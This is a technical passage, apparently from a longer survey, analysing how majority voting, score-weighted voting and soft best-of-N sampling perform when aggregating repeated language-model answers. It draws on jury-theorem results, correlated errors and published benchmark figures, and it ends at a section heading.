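The first term comes from drawing a limited number of samples. At p = 0.3, it is 0.0084 with 25 samples and 0.0021 with 100, while the second term is 0.49 for any number of samples. The formula measures how well the vote share works as a confidence estimate, not the chance that the vote is wrong. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and no other answer is above 0.3, the second term is 0.36, but the correct answer will still win almost every large vote.

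A developer can't tell from the vote count alone whether the most common answer is right. Goodin, writing about elections between two options, noted that if many voters split 60 to 40, the average voter is right either 60 or 40 percent of the time, but the split doesn't show which. More voters would only make those two numbers more precise. To learn whether a model's most common answers tend to be right, the developer needs questions with known answers.

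### Independent samples, shared misconceptions

The jury theorem's assumption of independence rarely holds for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, secret ballots do not guarantee independence. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and they share a language and ways of reasoning. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors make the same mistake.

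Several theorists have modelled this dependence between voters. In one model from 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991, with a 1992 version) describes the dependence through the correlation between pairs of voters. Kaniovski (2008) proved, for one family of models with equally competent voters, that positive correlation makes the jury less reliable. Adding voters to such a jury can reduce its reliability until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more starts to help.

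A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of the loss. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. At ρ = 0.375, nine votes are worth 2.25 independent ones, and a million are worth fewer than 2.7.

Once the question, prompt and model are fixed, repeated samples are independent in the sense that each uses fresh random draws and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. But the samples share the model's training and the wording of the question. If these lead the model to misread a question, the same wrong answer becomes more likely in every sample. Drawing more samples gives a more accurate estimate of that answer's probability but doesn't lower it.

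Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, that applies here. Votes become independent once we hold fixed everything that influences them jointly, but in some misleading situations the average voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. They therefore offer a weaker theorem that lets competence vary from case to case and requires only that it be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their accuracy approaches a limit that can be less than 1. That limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

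When a language model answers yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of majority voting approaches a limit as the number of votes grows. That limit is the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time, with evenly split questions counting half. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of its questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 60 percent of the time on average, but a majority vote of 51 samples is right only about 50 percent of the time, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 60 percent average would wrongly predict 92.6 percent. The model also fails the weaker theorem's requirement, since it is right 30 percent of the time on many questions and 70 percent of the time on none.

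Asking several different models has so far reduced the problem less than one might hope, even though they don't share all their weights and training data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of how sentences relate to each other, and found that their votes carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and the majority on only 84.3 percent.

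*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a theoretical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In this model, when committee members' errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee is.

### How often the wrong answer wins

Li and Long measured wrong majorities on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They drew nine samples per problem from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

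| Result of nine votes | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer leads | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Tie for first place | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct answer appears but a wrong one outvotes it | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Correct answer never appears | 21.8% | 20.6% |

A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4 percent of problems for the first model and 27.2 percent for the second. In most of these cases, none of the nine samples contained the correct answer, so no selection rule could have found it. An ideal evaluator could have corrected the result only for the 6.6 percent, plus some ties.

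Nine samples are too few to establish which answer the model is most likely to give when the top answers have similar probabilities. An answer with probability 0.1 also has a 39 percent chance of not appearing in nine samples, so some of the missing answers would probably appear in a larger batch. Li and Long limited each sample to 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), which may have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. The true share of misconceptions could be lower than the share in the table.

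Newer models that reason at length before answering show the same pattern on harder problems. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 contest questions, mostly from 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43 percent of the time (95 percent interval 32 to 56).

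They then tried to correct the votes by drawing eight more responses and overriding the original result if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. When the eight came from the same model, this hardly ever changed the result, and it never did when the rule required seven of them to agree. We would expect this if the original errors came from the model rather than from bad luck in sampling.

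Changing the method worked better. When the same model wrote eight programs to compute the answer and at least six had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred cases and made no right ones wrong. Using responses from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per hundred. However, no combination of two models clearly beat voting among the more accurate model's responses alone, even when there were only eight of them.

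On difficult questions, voting can lower accuracy more often than it raises it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science test. A vote over all 64 was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

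The two findings are compatible because the losses were mostly small and some gains were large. A question that the model gets right 10 percent of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that it gets right 40 percent of the time can gain 60. Bahuguna counted any loss as harm, so the share of harmed questions overstates the damage. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which makes its result less informative.

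Strong agreement among samples did not reliably indicate that the majority answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their majority answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise drew the full 64. This used about a third fewer samples but did not improve accuracy. Strong agreement on a wrong answer does further harm when developers train a model on its own majority answers, because the training reinforces the mistake.

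Whether reasoning makes this better or worse is hard to tell from comparisons between models, which differ in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, got around this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For each question, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong samples give the same wrong answer:

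$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is how many of them give the wrong answer a. A high value means that the wrong answers concentrate on a few options, which makes them harder to outvote.

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Part of the increase could arise because a reasoning model errs on different, harder questions. But when only questions that both modes got wrong were counted, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

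Reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. Voting risks choosing a wrong answer on these questions, but it almost never did so where most samples were right. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed roughly a quarter of the errors, both for reasoning models and for the others.

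Althoubi's results suggest that better models are less likely to get most of their samples wrong, but that when they do, the correct answer is less likely to win the vote. When fewer than half of the samples were correct, the correct answer won 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

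More votes move accuracy in only one direction on a single yes-or-no question, but the average over a set of questions can change direction. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on high-school physics questions rose and then fell as they drew more samples. Accuracy kept rising on the questions where the correct answer was the most common and kept falling on the rest.

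The average accuracy reverses direction as votes are added because the two groups of questions change at different speeds. In Liu's formula for the effect of two more votes, the factor $[p(1-p)]^{n+1}$ shrinks quickly as n grows when p is far from one half, and slowly when p is close to it. Accuracy therefore settles after a few votes on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It keeps changing for much longer on questions near an even split, so those questions determine how the average changes at large N.

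Liu built five sets of yes-or-no questions, all of which give 75 percent accuracy with a single sample. The table shows how a majority vote affects accuracy on each set.

| Share of questions, by chance that one sample is right | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 25 | N = 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% at 1, 25% at 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 67% at 1, 33% at 0.25 | 75% | 70.1% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
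| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | 75% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 70% |
| 58% at 1, 21% at 0.6, 21% at 0.2 | 75% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| 49% at 1, 51% at 0.51 | 75% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 78.6% | 100% |

In the third row, accuracy on the easy questions is nearly full within five votes, and after that the slow decline on the hard ones outweighs any further gain. In the fourth row, accuracy drops early on the questions where the model has a clear misconception, but slow improvement on the questions at 0.6 then more than offsets the loss. The last row ends at 100 percent but has gained less than four points by N = 101.

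For a mixture of just two kinds of question, Chen and colleagues derived the best number of samples. If a share α of the questions has probability $p_1$ above one half and the rest have probability $p_2$ below it, the peak is near

$$N^*=2\,\frac{\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

For the third row, the formula gives 4.6, and the true peak is at five samples. The formula applies only when accuracy rises and then falls. For that to happen, the hard questions must be closer to an even split than the easy ones, so that they settle later, and there must be enough easy questions for the first extra votes to help. Chen and colleagues reverse the inequality in the second condition. As printed, their theorem implies that accuracy in the third row should rise steadily, which is impossible because it starts at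 75 percent and ends at 70.

The curve can change direction more often when there are more kinds of question. Liu constructed a set of questions for which it does so infinitely many times, although its rises and falls total at most 50 percentage points. Nothing suggests that real benchmarks behave this way. In Bahuguna's data, the average rose even though results got worse on most questions.

Single-sample accuracy is a poor guide to which model will do best after voting. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu reports a case where the model with lower single-sample accuracy overtook the other after voting. A model whose errors are mostly random has more to gain from voting than one that makes the same errors every time.

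Predicting the accuracy of a larger vote from a smaller one is risky for the same reason. Liu proves that, without further assumptions about the questions, a test with J labelled samples per question determines only the accuracy of votes over up to J samples. Adding questions makes those accuracy estimates more precise, but two sets of questions can have the same accuracy at every vote size up to J and still differ at larger sizes.

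## What changes when votes are weighted by the evaluator's scores?

A score-weighted vote uses both the vote count and the evaluator's scores, whereas a majority vote uses only the count and top-score selection uses only the scores. Compared with top-score selection, one overrated sample is less likely to decide the result, but a correct answer that the model rarely finds is also less likely to win, even if the evaluator scores it highly.

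### Probability times average score

Let p(a) be the probability that a sample ends in answer a, and let w(a) be the average score of the samples that do. Out of N samples, about N × p(a) end in a, so their scores add up to about N × p(a) × w(a). By the law of large numbers, the total divided by N settles at the product of the two:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\,r_i\;\longrightarrow\;p(a)\,w(a)$$

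The correct answer c wins a large vote if its product is the largest. When scores are positive, this means that for every wrong answer a

$$\frac{w(c)}{w(a)}>\frac{p(a)}{p(c)}$$

A weighted vote picks the answer with the highest total score, so if a wrong answer is twice as common as the correct one, the correct one can win only if its average score is more than twice as high. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the number of samples N grows, the weighted vote's expected accuracy converges exponentially fast to a limit determined by how common each answer is and its average score.

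If the ten samples from the first section reflect the model's real probabilities, the correct answer A has probability 0.4 and an average score of 0.625, for a product of 0.25. The product is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 for B and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for C. A bell-curve estimate like the one for the majority vote gives A a 70 percent chance of beating B in a weighted vote with 25 samples, 85 percent with 100 and 98 percent with 400. In a plain majority vote with 400 samples, A would beat B about 2 percent of the time.

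*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the effect with a question that has only two possible answers. If correct samples get twice the weight of wrong ones, the correct answer wins with just over a third of the samples instead of just over half. When each sample is right with probability 0.6, those weights raise the accuracy of a five-sample vote from 68.3 to 91.3 percent. A plain majority vote needs more than 40 samples to reach the same accuracy.

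The weights can also come from the model itself, without an evaluator. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts the model's responses off partway, has the model finish them again, and weights each answer by how often the new completions return to it. If they return to correct answers more often than to wrong ones, the weighted vote can converge to the correct answer even when a wrong answer is more common and a plain majority vote fails.

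Top-score selection therefore depends on the highest scores going to correct samples, whereas a weighted vote depends on the average score of each answer being about right. An evaluator can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Weighting can fail to raise the limit of voting accuracy even when the evaluator gives correct solutions higher scores on average, because it can still give high scores to one particular wrong answer while the average over all wrong samples stays low. Wu and colleagues' informal remark that higher average scores for correct solutions are enough is therefore too strong.

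| Answer | Share of samples | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| One wrong answer | 30% | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| All other wrong answers together | 30% | 0.10 | 0.030 |

Here correct samples average 0.60 and wrong ones 0.475, so the evaluator is better than random. A majority vote returns the correct answer, but the weighted vote converges to a wrong one, so drawing more samples makes the error more likely. With enough samples, weighting does no harm if the correct answer's average score is at least as high as that of each wrong answer on the same question.

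### How much can one sample do?

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and we divide each answer's total by the number of samples N, one sample adds at most 1/N to an answer's total. If the evaluator misjudges a fraction ε of the samples, by any amount, the gap between two answers changes by at most ε, so a correct answer that was ahead by more than ε still wins. With top-score selection, a single misjudged sample can decide the result at any N.

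In the earlier example, half of all samples are correct and 1 percent are wrong but outscore everything else. Suppose the overrated samples score 1.0, the correct ones 0.8 and the other 49 percent 0.3. The overrated samples then supply only about 1.8 percent of the total weight, however large N becomes. Even if every wrong sample gave the same answer, that answer's frequency times its average score would be 0.157, against 0.40 for the correct answer. At N = 100, the weighted vote is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, while top-score selection is right 37 percent of the time.

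Averaging also helps against heavy-tailed Student-t errors and Gaussian errors that are twice as large on wrong samples, both of which eventually make top-score selection fail. Both kinds of error average zero, so they cancel within each answer's total. The model in the earlier table of error types is right half the time. Under either kind of error, a weighted vote over 100 of its samples would be right more than 99 percent of the time, even if all its wrong samples agreed.

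Shared errors, such as a bias toward long solutions or toward one misreading of the question, do not cancel and remain in w(a).

### When the correct answer is rare

Weighted voting also limits the influence of a single good sample. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.05 and always gets the maximum score of 1, while a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and an average score of 0.1. Multiplying probability by average score gives 0.05 for the correct answer and 0.06 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer wins with enough samples. Top-score selection would return the correct answer whenever it appeared, which happens in 96 percent of batches of 64. The weighted vote would favor the correct answer with enough samples only if the wrong answer's average score were below 0.083.

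*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Only one of 16 solutions was correct, and the evaluator gave it the highest score. Top-score selection would have returned it, but the weighted vote chose a different answer because the correct one had only one vote.

An evaluator that scored every wrong sample 0 would avoid this problem. Real evaluators rarely give scores that low, so the small scores for a common wrong answer add up.

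### Choosing the weights

In the ten-sample example, adding 1 to every score changed the winner of the weighted vote from A to B. Adding a larger constant brings the weighted vote closer to a plain majority vote, because the differences between scores matter less. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the winner.

With exponential weights, $e^{\beta r}$, adding a constant to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged, which suits evaluators trained on preference pairs. But changing the scale of the scores can now change the winner. In the ten-sample example, B wins if β is below about 1, A wins between about 1 and 4.4, and C wins above that. Each answer's total weight is proportional to its probability under soft best-of-N, so the vote returns the answer that soft best-of-N would return most often.

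The table compares several ways of combining the same ten scores. Log-odds weights are log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the score treated as a probability.

| Rule | A (correct) | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.95 | A |
| Average score per answer | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.95 | C |
| Sum of log-odds | 2.07 | −2.07 | 2.94 | C |
| Sum of exponentials, β = 4 | 50.0 | 25.8 | 44.7 | A |
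| Sum of exponentials, β = 5 | 94.6 | 39.3 | 115.6 | C |
| Votes among the five top-scoring samples | 4 | 0 | 1 | A |

Averaging each answer's scores removes p(a) from the limit and leaves only w(a). It also brings back the winner's curse. A large batch usually contains many answers that appear only once, so each of their averages is based on a single score, and at least one of those scores is likely to be too high by chance. Averaging failed badly when Wang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities as weights, and it can fail the same way with an evaluator's scores.

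Log-odds weights come from the theory of voting. Suppose a committee chooses between two equally likely options, and voter i is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of the option it supports by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the committee is most likely to be right if each vote has the weight

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

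Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. It therefore takes six of the weaker voters to outvote the stronger one, whereas two would be enough if the weights were the probabilities. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other side.

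In practice someone has to estimate these probabilities. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) bounds the error of a committee whose weights come from each voter's past record. The record length its theorem requires is inversely proportional to how often the voter is wrong, or how often the voter is right if that is rarer. The voters with the largest weights therefore need the longest records. A voter who is right 99 percent of the time needs a record ten times as long as one who is right 90 percent of the time.

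The theorem doesn't apply well to samples from one language model. Thirty samples that share a misreading, each with a score of 0.6, have total log-odds of about 12. That would mean a probability above 99.999 percent if the samples were independent, but the evaluator may have made the same mistake thirty times. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so weighting by them removes the protection against a single overrated sample. In the table, C wins because one score of 0.95 outweighs four decent ones. That would be sensible if 0.95 were the chance that C is correct and the samples were independent evidence, but the evaluator was wrong about C.

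In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tried another way to combine votes with scores, taking a majority vote among only the top-ranked samples. On GSM8K, this worked better than choosing the verifier's top-ranked sample, whose accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The best number of samples to include in the vote was about three to five out of 100, and about 30 out of 3,200.

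A vote among only the top-scoring samples uses just the order of the scores, so their zero point and unit don't matter. How well it protects against overrated samples depends on the cutoff. In the 1 percent example, if the top tenth vote, overrated samples have about a tenth of the votes and the correct answer wins easily. If only the top hundredth vote, overrated samples have nearly all the votes.

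### Weighted votes against plain votes

Wu and colleagues compared three rules on the same batches of solutions. Four models answered GSM8K and MATH500 problems, and one evaluator with 34 billion parameters scored every solution. The three smaller models generated 32 solutions per problem, and the largest generated 8.

| Model | Test | Majority vote | Top-score selection | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
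| Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 36.1% | 40.3% | 39.7% |
| Llemma-7B | MATH500 | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MATH500 | 35.4% | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| Llemma-34B | MATH500 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 85.7% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Llemma-7B | GSM8K | 80.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 84.6% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llemma-34B | GSM8K | 84.3% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.4 points. It beat top-score selection in three comparisons and lost in five, and all but one of those differences were under a point. With a large evaluator and at most 32 samples, overrated samples had probably not yet hurt top-score selection much, so the vote had little to correct.

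Wu and colleagues also tested a tree search that scores partial solutions and continues the higher-scoring ones more often. On its output, weighted voting scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than a plain majority vote in six comparisons, and 1.0 and 1.5 points lower in the other two. They suggest that the search had already removed most low-scoring solutions, so the remaining scores were too similar for weighting to make much difference.

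Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, went up to much larger batches. They subtracted the batch's average score from each score, divided the result by the batch's standard deviation, and then used exponential weights. This fixes the zero point and the unit for each question. But if all the scores are nearly equal, the division magnifies differences that may be pure noise.

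Standardising the scores also does not cap the influence of one sample. If one of 24 samples scores above the rest and the others are tied, its standardised score is 4.8, and with β = 1 it holds 87 percent of the total weight. Scores that follow a bell curve are much less extreme, and with the same β the top sample of 512 would typically hold about 2.5 percent.

On MATH500, with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B and the evaluator ArmoRM, the accuracy of the weighted vote rose from 74.2 percent at N = 24 to 77.8 percent at N = 512, while the accuracy of top-score selection fell from 71.0 to 69.8 percent. Singh and Chowdhury attribute the decline to reward hacking, but the drop from the peak of 71.4 percent is eight problems out of 500, and accuracy went up and down along the way. The final gap of eight points between the two rules is much firmer evidence than the decline.

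Most of that gap seems to come from pooling the samples rather than from the scores. One comparison method ignores the evaluator and stops sampling once one answer is clearly the most common. It was right 75.4 percent of the time with up to 24 samples and 77.4 percent with up to 512. At the larger limit, the weighted vote was ahead by only two problems.

Changing the evaluator shows more clearly what the scores contribute. The table gives results for the same model with 24 samples. With a single sample, the model was right 63.6 percent of the time.

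| Evaluator | Top-score selection | Weighted vote | Vote without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Skywork V1 | 68.6% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| ArmoRM | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.8% | 78.8% | 75.4% |

Depending on the evaluator, results varied by 14.2 points for top-score selection and by 6.0 for the weighted vote. With FsfairX, top-score selection did slightly worse than a single sample, and weighting recovered most of the loss. But with either FsfairX or ArmoRM, the developer would have done better by ignoring the scores.

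The benefit of weighting votes by score also depends on the sampling model. With ArmoRM and 24 samples, the weighted vote beat top-score selection for all five models tested, by 3.2 to 8.2 points. It beat the unweighted vote only for the two weakest models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-Mini, by 0.6 and 2.8 points, and trailed it by 0.4 to 1.2 points for the other three. Li and colleagues' results with davinci and code-davinci-002 also showed that the scores help most when the model's own votes are poor.

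Singh and Chowdhury also built a rule in which the evaluator mainly affects when to stop sampling. The rule stops once there is strong evidence that more than half of all the model's samples would give the same answer. Bad scores can delay stopping, but they can't weaken the statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers only what the model tends to answer, so the rule stops as quickly for a confidently wrong model as for a right one.

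With a limit of 512 samples, the rule stopped early on 65.2 percent of the problems, and 94.5 percent of those answers were correct. It used the weighted vote for the rest. Overall, it answered 78.0 percent of the problems correctly, with an average of 196 samples per problem.

### Weighted votes against top-score selection

A weighted vote is less able than top-score selection to find rare correct answers. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured how much this ability can help. The evaluator is a model trained to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer, and it scores a sample highly if the sample's reasoning is probable given its answer. Korman drew 32 samples per question from a small model with 0.6 billion parameters and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect samples.

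| Questions | Top-score selection | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority (141) | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority (331) | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority (1,387) | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority (2,096) | 99.5% | 99.1% |

On GSM8K, choosing the evaluator's top-scored sample scored 76.5 percent and voting scored 75.4 percent. The evaluator gained about 27 questions where correct samples were in the minority and lost about 23 where they were in the majority. Using the better method for each kind of question would have scored about 81 percent, but this requires knowing which kind each question is. Korman did not test a weighted vote, so it is unclear how much of that gain one would capture. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the evaluator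 was so accurate that counting votes could improve the results very little.

Kim and colleagues tested weighted voting with 64 samples per problem from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used two evaluators. One was a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step. The other was a probe, a small network that reads the sampling model's internal activations.

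| Test | Majority vote | Process model, top score | Process model, weighted | Probe, top score | Probe, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.2% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.4% | 52.2% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| AMC12 | 44.0% | 55.2% | 48.5% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| AIME | 35.9% | 46.9% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 47.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 27.9% | 33.9% | 29.7% | 33.4% | 32.1% |

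Weighting votes by the process reward model's scores lowered accuracy on all five tests, by up to 8 points. Weighting by the probe's scores raised accuracy slightly on three tests and lowered it slightly on AIME and Omni-MATH, the two hardest. All ten weighted results were still better than a plain majority vote.

The difference between the two evaluators probably comes from the scale of their scores. On Omni-MATH, both ranked a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 88 percent of the time, but the process reward model's probabilities were off by 22 points on average and the probe's by 12. Weighting lowered the process reward model's result on that test by 4.2 points and the probe's by 1.3. The process reward model's weighted results were also close to the majority vote, as we would expect if its scores for right and wrong answers differed too little to outweigh the vote counts.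 Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The effect of weighting varied with the sampling model. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, weighting votes by the probe's scores raised accuracy from 23.9 to 33.8 percent. The probe ranked 79 percent of that model's solution pairs correctly, against more than 95 percent for the two other models in this comparison. On AIME, weighting raised accuracy from 61.2 to 63.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and lowered it from 52.2 to 50.9 percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

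Kim and colleagues' own method learns the combination. Their multi-sequence verifier is a single network layer that takes as input the sampling model's activations for all 64 answers at once, along with the share of samples that agree with each answer. It learned how much weight to give that agreement by training on 224 problems. It beat every method in the table on all five tests, by 1.1 points on MATH and 3.4 on AMC12. It requires access to the sampling model's activations, which developers who use a commercial model through its interface usually don't have.

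## Does choosing at random in proportion to score help?

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). Several high-scoring samples share the probability, so a sample with an inflated score is not certain to be chosen. But the method still returns a single sample, regardless of how many others agree with it. In tests, it has somewhat reduced the harm from a faulty evaluator when β was well chosen.

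### One draw or a vote

In the ten-sample example, one inflated score makes top-score selection return the wrong answer C. Soft best-of-N returns the correct answer A at most 44 percent of the time, whatever β is. A vote that sums the same exponential weights for each answer returns A every time for any β between about 1 and 4.4.

Some recent methods take this second route. *VecCISC* (2026) turns a critic model's confidence scores into exponential weights, adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) computes a similar total, using the model's own certainty as the score. Neither method chooses among the samples at random.

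The earlier example with 1 percent overrated samples shows the same difference in large batches. Suppose again that the overrated samples score 1.0, the correct half score 0.8, and the other wrong samples score 0.3. Suppose also that all the wrong samples give the same answer.

| β | Soft best-of-N is right | Vote with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | tie |
| 2 | 72% | right |
| 7 | 90% | right |
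| 20 | 48% | wrong |
| 40 | 2% | wrong |

Soft best-of-N is right at most 90 percent of the time, and it reaches that rate only when β is near 7. The vote is right for any β up to about 19.5, so a developer has much more room for error in choosing β. Top-score selection does slightly better than soft best-of-N here, but only if N is close to 6.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* calculates how much accuracy is lost by drawing at random when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the scores favour the correct answer by log-odds that average 1 across questions, with a standard deviation of 1. Always returning the higher-scoring answer is right 84 percent of the time, while drawing an answer with the probabilities implied by the log-odds is right about 70 percent of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by five raises the accuracy of random drawing to 83 percent, because it then nearly always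 returns the higher-scoring answer.

Drawing at random does better than voting when the answer with the largest total is wrong. At β = 5 in the ten-sample example, the vote always returns C, while soft best-of-N returns the correct answer, A, 38 percent of the time. A developer can also use soft best-of-N for summaries and other responses that have no final answer to count.

### What the draw approximates

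Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes response y. As N grows with β fixed, the output of soft best-of-N approaches the *exponentially tilted distribution*:

$$P_\beta(y)=\frac{P(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

This distribution gives the highest average score for a given departure from the model's own output, if we measure the departure by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

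The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can sample the tilted distribution directly, because its denominator is an average over every response the model could write. Soft best-of-N replaces that average with an average over N samples.

The meaning of λ differs between papers. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, λ is a temperature, equal to 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues use λ for β itself. A developer who copies λ = 0.1 from the first paper into the second paper's formula therefore changes β from 10 to 0.1. We use β throughout.

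For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\beta\,\|\,P_{N,\beta})\le\frac{\sinh^2(\beta/2)}{N}$$

where $P_{N,\beta}$ is the output distribution of soft best-of-N. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N but grows very quickly with β. At β = 2, about 140 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01. At β = 10, the guarantee takes about 550,000.

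The paper also argues, mistakenly, that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general. Take a model with two equally likely responses that score 0 and 1, and set β = 2. An exact calculation gives a divergence of 0.0017 for 10 samples and 0.000013 for 100, so ten times as many samples reduce it more than a hundredfold. The paper's formula gives 0.058 and 0.0058. The errors in the output probabilities are roughly proportional to 1/N, and KL divergence depends on the square of small errors, so the divergence falls roughly as 1/N² and the approximation is better than the theorem suggests.

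With β fixed, extra samples eventually stop mattering, because a larger batch brings the output closer to the tilted distribution instead of pushing it further into the score tail. But the tilted distribution still favors answers that the evaluator scores highly, so an evaluator bias toward long answers makes them more likely at any N.

The scores also need an upper limit, or at least a thin tail. With heavy-tailed scores, such as those with the Student-t errors discussed earlier, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is infinite, so there is no tilted distribution to approach. In a large enough batch, the top-scoring sample gets nearly all the probability, however small β is. Replacing scores with ranks avoids this.

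### When smoothing should help

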